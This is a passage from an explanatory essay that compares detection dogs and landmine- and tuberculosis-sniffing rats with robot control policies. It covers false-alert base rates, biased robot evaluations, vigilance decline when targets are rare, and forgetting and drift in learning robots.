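Even an accurate dog can give mostly false alerts if targets are rare. Suppose a dog has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of the bags it searches contain a target. In 10,000 bags, the results would on average be:

| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alerts | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Dog does not alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

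Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, or about 15%. The general formula is

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If half the bags in a test contained targets, the same dog's alerts would be correct about 95% of the time. Quoting that figure in court would badly overstate the evidence from an alert on ordinary luggage. The dog's silence, though, is very reliable when targets are rare, because only 10 of the 9,415 bags it passes contain a target.

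Improving the dog's sensitivity would hardly help, because even if it found every target, only about 17% of its alerts would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99% instead would increase that share to 48%. How readily the dog should alert still depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alert. For an explosives dog, six or seven alerts for each real bomb might be acceptable.

A second dog could check every bag that the first one alerted to. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would alert to 81 of the 90 bags with targets and about 25 of the 495 without. About 77% of the double alerts would then be correct, though the search would miss nine more targets. But dogs with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Karpinsky and colleagues found that marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers often use to label and store explosives,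 caused a particularly high number of false alerts. The second handler also mustn't know that the first dog alerted, because that would bring back the red-paper problem.

A specificity of 95% per box is much less impressive than 95% per search. If a dog correctly ignores 95% of empty boxes and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 40% chance of giving at least one false alert in a row of ten empty boxes (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The calculations also assume that the dog stays equally accurate when targets are rare. The next section covers reasons to doubt this.

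### Information a real robot will not have

The walking policies described earlier can't see an operator's face or posture, so nobody can cue them as von Osten cued Hans. But a simulator can supply information that a real robot lacks, such as its exact speed, the friction of the floor and the position of every object. A policy that uses this information may pass every simulated test and then fail on a real robot.

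The 47 inputs of the humanoid controller in the first section don't include the robot's forward speed. The exact speed is available in simulation, but legged robots usually have to estimate it from other readings. If the designer had included the exact speed, the policy could have learned to rely on it, and simulated tests would not have revealed the problems this would cause on a real robot.

Exact information can still be useful in training, as long as the final policy doesn't need it. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Joonho Lee and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that received the simulator's exact data on the ground and on the robot's contact with it. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher using only readings the real robot could provide. The student's score is the one to report, because the teacher's score shows what would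 be possible with information the robot won't have.

Engineers can look for leaks much as Pfungst did with blinders. They can replace one input at a time with a noisy or delayed version, like a real sensor's, and rerun the test. If the success rate collapses, the policy was relying on unrealistically good information.

### Tests the policy has already met

For years, researchers tested game-playing agents on Atari games that always responded the same way to the same sequence of button presses, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Marlos Machado and colleagues discussed the Brute, a program that did this without using the screen. They recommended making the game ignore a new button press 25% of the time and repeat the previous one. A memorised sequence then soon fails, while an agent that responds to the screen can recover.

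Robot tests can have the same weakness. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. For *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Xueyang Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Success rates that had been above 90% on the standard tasks fell, in some cases to zero. When the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, the policies still made grasping movements.

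If a robot still grasps after the target has been replaced, it has made the equivalent of a false alert in a blank search. A test in which the right object is always present can't detect this mistake. These policies take written instructions, so they aren't nonlinguistic, but a nonlinguistic policy that had memorised its movements would also score well on the standard test.

Engineers can also overuse a test without ever training on it, because keeping the best of many versions partly selects for luck. An engineer should therefore retest the chosen version in new situations, as Volmary retested the dogs, and report the second score without using it to choose a different version.

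### People who help the robot

An operator can help a robot a great deal without meaning to. The operator might put an object within easy reach of the arm, steer a walking robot round loose gravel, or catch it just before it falls. Operators have good reason to catch an expensive machine, but they need to record each time they do.

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at a task. It succeeds 70 times by itself and fails 10 times. In the other 20 attempts the operator steps in, and the robot then finishes 15 of them. There are at least three ways to report this:

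| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count every finished attempt | 85% |
| Leave out the attempts with help | 88% |
| Count only unaided successes | 70% |

Leaving out the rescues gives the highest figure because it removes the attempts in which the robot was most likely to be in trouble. The 70% may be slightly too low, since an anxious operator sometimes steps in when the robot would have managed. The robot's true unaided success rate is between 70% and 90%, and the number of rescues is the best guide to how much supervision it needs. The same problem arises with working dogs when a handler repeats a command or leads the dog back for another sniff.

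Some researchers now use blind tests for robots. For *RoboArena* (2025), Pranav Atreya, Karl Pertsch and colleagues asked evaluators at seven universities to choose their own tasks and run two policies on each, without knowing which was which. They used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven policies. Because the evaluators chose the tasks, developers couldn't prepare for a fixed test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies in random order without telling the operators which one was running.

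In robot tests, blinding stops an operator from giving a favourite policy easier starting positions, rescuing it sooner or scoring it more generously. With dogs, it also stops the animal from picking up on what the person knows. A robot with a camera could do the same, for instance if the operator's hand always lingers near the right object before the test begins.

Real robot trials are slow, so engineers often run too few. In the drawer experiment described earlier, for example, the policy trained with Robometer had 3 fewer successes in 120 trials than the one trained on the simulator's own record, which could easily be luck. But in 17 more trials, it opened only the wrong drawer, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

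Adding trials until the new policy pulls ahead makes a lucky result more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), by David Snyder and colleagues, offers a statistical test for checking results as they come in. Engineers can stop early if one policy is clearly better, or continue if the result is unclear, while keeping the risk of a false conclusion within the limit they set at the start. Dog trainers could use the same method to compare two ways of teaching an alert, if they tested enough dogs.

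## Keeping performance up when targets and rewards are rare

An explosives dog may find a target in almost every training search, then work for months at an airport without finding one. Its rewards become rare because few of the airport searches contain a target, and because the handler often can't tell at the time whether an alert is correct. A handler who gives the dog its toy anyway may be rewarding false alerts, as Lex's handler did, but withholding the toy may extinguish correct ones.

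Training often does little to prepare dogs for searches where targets are rare. *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules* (DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 38 professional handlers. Three-quarters ran no more than one blank search in a training session, and 13% never ran any.

### A path that was always clean

*The role of context specificity in learning* (Irit Gazit, Allen Goldblatt and Joseph Terkel, 2005) describes four experiments with the same seven highly trained explosives-detection dogs.

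In the first, the dogs worked alternately on two very similar paths. Path A always had five hidden explosives and path B never had any. Within a few sessions, the dogs searched path B less keenly, often walking slowly where they would normally trot or run. They searched path A as well as ever.

In the second experiment, the dogs worked only on path B, where the experimenters now hid one explosive every fourth day. The dogs were significantly less likely to find it than they had been to find explosives in the first experiment.

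The scarcity of targets alone could have caused this, so the third experiment kept the same schedule but moved to path C, which was new to the dogs and very similar to path B. The dogs searched harder there and were more likely to find the explosive. Their poor work on path B must therefore have come largely from what they had learned about that path.

Finally, the experimenters tried to restore the dogs' motivation to search path B by hiding one explosive there in each of 12 daily sessions, but motivation did not return to normal.

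Gazit and colleagues call this learning "to some extent irreversible", which may be too strong. One explosive per session is far fewer than the five on path A, and more might have reversed it. All the dogs also did the experiments in the same order, so the novelty of path C may have helped them there. Still, the results suggest that a dog that patrols the same fence every day may miss a bomb there, even if it searches well and passes its tests in new places.

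### Searching and alerting

A detection dog searches until it smells a target, and then it alerts. Food or play rewards the alert, and the smell of a target rewards the search because it signals that food or play is coming. When targets are rare, the search usually goes unrewarded, but every alert to a real target can still be rewarded.

Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues (2023), in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, tested which part suffers. They taught 18 shelter dogs to sniff three ports in a panel and hold their nose for four seconds in any port that smelled of smokeless powder. A correct alert earned a treat, but correctly leaving all three ports alone earned nothing. The dogs worked in two nearly identical rooms, and at first 90% of the trials in both rooms had a target. The researchers then cut this to 10% in one room for five days:

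| | Room with 90% targets | Room with 10% targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 93% | 33% |
| Ran out of time | 3% | 53% |
| Average time before the first sniff | 8 s | 26 s |
| Alerts when the dog had sniffed the target | 98% | 98% |

The dogs still recognised smokeless powder and alerted to it, but they often didn't search well enough to find it, so more practice at recognising the smell would have helped little. A handler could learn more from watching how promptly the dog starts searching and whether it checks everywhere.

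These dogs all recovered in their first session after the researchers restored the targets, unlike the dogs on path B, possibly because they now had 36 chances of a treat per session and the dogs on path B had only one.

Some handlers give a dog a "toy break" during a long search. In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II* (2023), the same research group tested something similar by giving nine of the dogs free food after about two-thirds of the trials, whatever they had just done. These dogs were right in 51% of trials in the low-target room, compared with 43% for dogs without free food, a difference that could easily be chance. They also gave false alerts in 26% of trials, compared with 8%. The second difference fell just short of statistical significance, but some of the food arrived soon after a false alert and may have reinforced it. Playing a tone the dogs had learned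 to associate with food did not improve their accuracy either.

The researchers suggest giving the food only after a dog has checked every port and moved on. This would occasionally reward a dog for missing a target, but in these experiments dogs that had checked every port rarely missed one.

### A harmless target at work

Trainers can keep a dog searching by hiding real targets where it works. But security staff often forbid explosives, even for training, in the places the dogs protect. In *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues (2015) tested whether a harmless target would work instead. They taught 21 dogs to alert to three explosives and one harmless odour, which for some dogs was vanillin, the main component of vanilla flavouring.

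*Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches* (Angle and Waggoner, 2017) describes a study in which three groups of seven dogs searched part of a closed school once or twice every weekday for six and a half weeks. Each search took about 20 minutes and covered four rooms with 12 hidden samples. Up to four of the samples were explosives for the first group and the harmless odour for the second, while the third group's searches never included a target. The handlers didn't know where any of the samples were. Twice during this period, every dog went back to its original training site for a refresher day with all four targets.

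The dogs without targets were searching less thoroughly after only three searches. When the researchers later put targets in the school for every dog, the dogs that had searched without targets detected 23% of them. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues report that these dogs needed six searches with explosives to catch up. The dogs that had found only the harmless odour did as well with explosives as the dogs that had been finding explosives all along.

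The findings about the refresher days are the most useful part of the study for a working trainer. All three groups did equally well on those days, so anyone who tested the dogs only at the training site would have missed the problem. The refresher days also did not stop the dogs' searching from declining in the school.

Porritt and colleagues had worried that the dogs might concentrate on the harmless odour and ignore explosives. That didn't happen in six weeks, though with seven dogs in each group the study could have missed a small effect. The study also didn't establish how many planted targets a dog needs. In *Maintaining performance in searching dogs*, Thrailkill, Porritt and colleagues looked at this in rats that had learned to search for either of two signals and then respond to it. Practice with one signal kept up the rats' response to the other, even when the practice signal was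 rare and even when the two signals involved different senses.

Planting targets isn't always possible. The 2023 study of free food notes that a hidden package may alarm the public, that there may be nobody to hide it, and that some private venues ban even harmless targets.

*Calibrating canines* (Maughan, Gadberry and colleagues, 2024) recommends confirming that a dog is ready to work before a search by using a standard harmless target, 1-bromooctane, a chemical that dogs are unlikely to meet by accident. This would reveal a dog that couldn't smell properly or had stopped alerting. But the dogs in the school could smell and alert and still searched badly, so to keep a dog searching, the trainer should hide the target in the search area. Somebody other than the handler should know where it is and confirm the alert. The handler can then click at once, which in the marker trial helped to keep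 dogs alerting for a short time without the ball.

### Getting a dog used to blank searches

Animals rewarded for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect.

One explanation is that an animal used to constant rewards quickly notices when they stop. A dog that has found a target in 90% of its searches should get three blank searches in a row only about once in a thousand times (0.1³). For a dog that has found a target in 20% of its searches, three blanks in a row will happen about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so they are little evidence that rewards have stopped. Another explanation is that the second dog has often carried on after a blank search and then found something, so blank searches have become part of the routine that leads to a reward.

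DeChant and colleagues used this effect to make searching more persistent. They made targets rarer in training but still rewarded every correct alert, so only the search went unrewarded.

Their first experiment used the same 18 shelter dogs and two rooms. Nine dogs trained with targets in 90% of trials throughout. For the other nine, the researchers lowered the share of trials with targets to 20% in steps of ten percentage points. A dog moved down a step after two sessions in a row with at least 85% correct, and went back a step if it fell below 85%. Both groups then spent five days in the other room, where only 10% of trials had a target.

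Dogs that had trained with fewer targets were right in 91% of those trials and found 98% of the targets, compared with 60% and 71% for the other dogs. These figures exclude Pumpkin, a dog who had the new training and then almost stopped working in both rooms, but the difference in accuracy was still significant with him included. Some dogs may not tolerate long runs of blanks, which would be useful to know before choosing them for airport work.

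In the second experiment, 23 certified explosives dogs searched six boxes arranged in a semicircle, working with their usual handlers. Neither the handler nor the experimenter knew which box, if any, held the target. In a first test with targets in 10% of trials, the dogs were right only 67% of the time. Unlike the shelter dogs, they kept searching, but they gave false alerts in more than a quarter of trials. Their handlers may have kept them searching, since many of the dogs were on a lead and handlers often sent them back to a box.

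Twelve of the dogs then had three days of training in which the share of trials with a target fell in steps from 90% to 20%, though two of them had reached only 30% by the end. The other 11 dogs trained at 90% for the same three days. On the fifth day, every dog did 20 trials with targets in 10% of them, 20 with targets in 5% and 20 with no targets. The dogs trained with fewer targets were 93% accurate according to the paper's abstract and 92% according to its detailed results. Both give 82% for the other dogs.

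Most of this difference came from false alerts. The dogs trained with fewer targets gave them in 8% of trials, and the other dogs in 17%. The test couldn't show much about how well the dogs found explosives, because only 3 of each dog's 60 trials contained any. A dog that checked every box and never alerted would have scored 95%. Misses were rare in both groups, and the small difference between the groups was not significant.

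The dogs that trained at 90% also improved, from 66% to 82%, perhaps because they had learned from the first test that trials could be blank. Their brief introduction to the equipment had included no blanks. The experiment is good evidence that practice with blanks reduces false alerts the next day, which is valuable when most alerts would otherwise be false. It doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

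DeChant and colleagues expect that a dog that never finds anything will eventually stop searching, however it was trained. They recommend both giving dogs practice at searches where targets are rare and planting harmless targets for them to find.

### Rats on minefields

APOPO, a Belgian organisation based in Tanzania, trains African giant pouched rats to scratch the ground when they smell a landmine. On a real minefield, nobody knows whether a scratch is correct, so the rats get no food there. They earn it at a nearby training site, where APOPO has buried inactive mines in known places.

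Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues (2014) report in *Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions* that five rats found 97.8% of mines while correct scratches earned food. When the food stopped, their accuracy fell substantially within about three days, and after it resumed they took four days on average to recover. Mahoney (2012) found in *Mine Detection Rats* that running rewarded sessions alongside the unrewarded ones made the decline smaller.

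In the 2014 experiment, each rat searched two plots a day and got food only for the mines it found in the second. When both plots were grassy, four of the five rats stayed accurate in the unrewarded plot, and the fifth, Malindi, began to miss mines only after 48 days.

The researchers then hoed the first plot down to bare soil, as if a machine had cleared it. One rat had died by then. Three of the remaining four began to miss mines in the bare plot, after 18, 21 and 26 days, but still found them in the grassy one. The fourth, Bila, found 87% of the mines in the bare plot and 96% in the grassy one. The rats had apparently learned that bare soil meant no food, much as the dogs had learned about path B. They had found nearly all the mines in bare plots while they were still getting food there, so hoeing had not made the mines too hard to smell.

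The rats did the grassy phase first, so they had already worked on unrewarded plots for weeks before the second phase, which may have made them quicker to give up. But the difference between the two plots on the same day is hard to explain unless the soil had an effect.

A training site has to look like the minefield, which isn't always possible. APOPO's alternative was to create opportunities to reward its rats on the minefield itself. Mahoney, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement for Operational Mine Detection Rats*, contaminated spots of ground by leaving TNT in contact with them overnight. The rats detected these spots very accurately at first, but less accurately as the days passed. In a later test on APOPO's training ground, five rats that got food only for finding contaminated spots still found mines accurately.

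### Rats in a tuberculosis laboratory

APOPO's rats also sniff sputum from people with suspected tuberculosis. A clinic first examines each sample under a microscope, a method that misses many cases. The rat then walks along a row of ten samples and pauses for five seconds over any that it judges positive. *Using giant African pouched rats to detect tuberculosis in human sputum samples* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2011) reports that the rat gets food only if the clinic had already found that sample positive, and that pausing at any other sample has no consequence.

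The known positives and the unknown samples come from the same clinics, so a rat can't easily use differences in handling to tell which ones might earn a reward. In 2010, the rats' alerts led APOPO to confirm tuberculosis in 716 patients whom the clinics had missed, which increased detected cases by 43%. Individual rats averaged 72% sensitivity and 86% specificity. Those figures were calculated using microscopy as the reference, so some of the "false" alerts may have been correct.

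More recent results support this. *Use of trained African giant pouched rats* (Soka, Mwimanzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 rats flagged 1,031 of 2,401 patients whom one hospital had found negative for tuberculosis, and a second microscopy confirmed 14% of those flagged. Doctors who didn't know the rats' results still diagnosed lung tuberculosis in 12% of the flagged patients whom microscopy had not confirmed, compared with 9% of the patients the rats had not flagged. A trainer who punished every unconfirmed alert would probably punish some correct ones.

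*Tuberculosis detection by pouched rats* (2017) describes a test with eight rats in which only about 5% of samples were positive. The researchers lowered the share of samples that could earn food from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, then raised it to 4% before returning to 2%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 2% than at any other level. Because of this return to 4%, tiredness or age alone probably doesn't explain the decline. In this laboratory, a batch of 1,000 samples should therefore include at least 40 known positives, though dogs in an airport might need more or fewer.

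Rewarding only known positives can also affect which cases the rats detect. Clinics more easily recognise samples with many bacteria, so those usually earn the rats food. *Using giant African pouched rats to detect human tuberculosis* (Poling, Mahoney and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which five rats trained only with samples that had few bacteria, and five trained with whatever the clinics sent. When tested on samples with few bacteria, the rats trained only on such samples found 83% of them, and the others found 55%. Including more of these samples among the known positives would help, but APOPO doesn't receive enough of them.

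### Policies that have stopped learning

Engineers usually freeze a walking controller's parameters before it goes into service, so it can't undergo extinction and doesn't need planted targets to keep it searching. A controller with no memory will react to its ten-thousandth empty corridor exactly as it did to the first if its sensor readings are the same.

The robot's performance can still decline because its joints wear, its camera gets dirty, or somebody polishes the floor, so regular tests with known answers are useful. An inspection robot could be sent past a planted leak every week. For a robot with a frozen policy, the leak would serve only as a test, whereas a planted target also helps to maintain a dog's searching.

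Some frozen policies have a memory, so what happens while they are in use can change their behaviour. In *RMA* (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to estimate conditions such as the load it was carrying from its recent movements, and to adjust its gait within fractions of a second. *LocoFormer* (2025), by Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal, describes a walking policy with a much longer memory. Without any change to its parameters, it could control robots it had not trained on and, in extreme cases, use its early falls to do better on later attempts.

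A searching policy with a long memory could, in principle, behave like the dogs on path B. If long runs of empty rooms in training were always followed by more empty rooms, it might learn to stop looking after a long run. Clearing its memory, which is impossible with a dog, would restore the searching at once. An engineer could also follow DeChant and colleagues by including long blank stretches in the simulation, with a target at the end of some of them.

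### Policies that learn in service

A policy that goes on learning at work can lose the habit of searching, but missing rewards alone may not be enough to cause this. Suppose an inspection robot looks carefully in 90% of rooms and expects a return of 1, but now gets 0 whatever it does. With the update rule from the first section, modified to compare each return with the expected one, the average push on its single parameter is

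0.9 × (0 − 1) × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) × (−0.9) = −0.09 + 0.09 = 0

When no target is present, searching carefully earns less reward than expected, but so does not searching, so the two effects cancel on average. Individual updates still shift the policy randomly, and algorithms that learn a separate value for each action can behave differently.

The result changes if looking uses energy. Suppose finding a leak earns 1, a careful look loses 0.1 for the energy used, and skipping the room earns nothing. If 90% of rooms have a leak, a careful look earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If only 1% do, it earns 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, and the robot will learn to skip rooms. Searching takes effort for a dog too, which may be partly why dogs stop.

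Unlike a dog trainer, the engineer can make the reward 20 times as large. A reward of 20 for each leak would make a careful look worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 again. But the robot would still find a leak only once in every 100 rooms, so it would learn slowly and erratically. Planted leaks could help, just as planted targets do with dogs. If they brought the share of rooms with a leak up to 15%, a careful look would be worth 0.05 even at the original reward. They would have to be in ordinary rooms, because if they were always in the same test bay, the robot could learn to look carefully only there, like the rats that searched only the grassy plot.

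### Forgetting and drift

The dogs stopped searching in the school but still worked well at the training site, so they had not forgotten their job. A neural network can lose a skill more completely, because training on a new task changes parameters that the old task also uses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), Huihan Liu and colleagues taught robot policies a series of tasks by imitation. Large pretrained models forgot much less than small policies trained from scratch, especially when the researchers mixed a few examples of the old tasks into the new training. Even when a large model's performance on an old task had fallen, a little retraining often restored it quickly, which is more like a dog's recovery from extinction than true forgetting.

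*Simple Recipe Works* (2026), by Jiaheng Hu and colleagues, found that large robot models forgot little when they learned one task after another by reinforcement learning that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, offers a partial explanation. Models forget more the further they move from their original behaviour, and those that learn from rewards for their own attempts tend to stay closer to it than those that learn by copying examples.

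These large models take written instructions, so they are not nonlinguistic policies. A walking controller with 40,000 parameters is more like the small policies that forgot more. There is also evidence that small networks can lose the ability to learn altogether. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot continuously while occasionally changing the floor's friction. With a standard algorithm, the robot did well at first but then kept getting worse. Changing the algorithm to keep refreshing little-used parts of the network largely prevented this decline.

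Small changes can also add up over many rounds of learning, which engineers call drift. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes robots that improved at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry by learning from their own attempts and from people's corrections. In each round, the engineers retrained the original pretrained model on the data collected so far instead of continuing from the latest version, which they found useful for avoiding drift.

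### Known answers for robots

Planted targets help maintain a dog's skills and show whether it still has them. Trials with known answers can do both for a policy that keeps learning. Liu and colleagues found that mixing examples of old tasks into the new training helps preserve old skills. A separate set of old tasks, which the policy never trains on, shows whether those skills have survived. Using the same set for both would hide forgetting, because the policy would have recently practised the tasks in the test.

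As with dogs, the test also needs enough trials to detect a decline. If an update lowers a robot's success rate on an old task from 95% to 85%, the robot still has about an 18% chance of succeeding in at least 19 of 20 trials. An engineer can test the new policy before it replaces the old one and discard the update if it fails.

Robots that learn at work also face the handler's problem of not knowing when a reward is due. They often rely on an automatic judge to decide whether they succeeded, and the drawer experiment showed what can happen when the judge is wrong. Engineers could let a robot learn only from attempts whose outcome someone has confirmed, as with the tuberculosis rats. That would protect it from false rewards but could leave out the hardest cases, as APOPO's known positives leave out many of the weak samples. Engineers could instead let the judge score everything and regularly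 test it on attempts that a person has already checked, including failures that look like successes. If the judge began to score those wrongly, they could stop the learning before the robot picked up the mistake.
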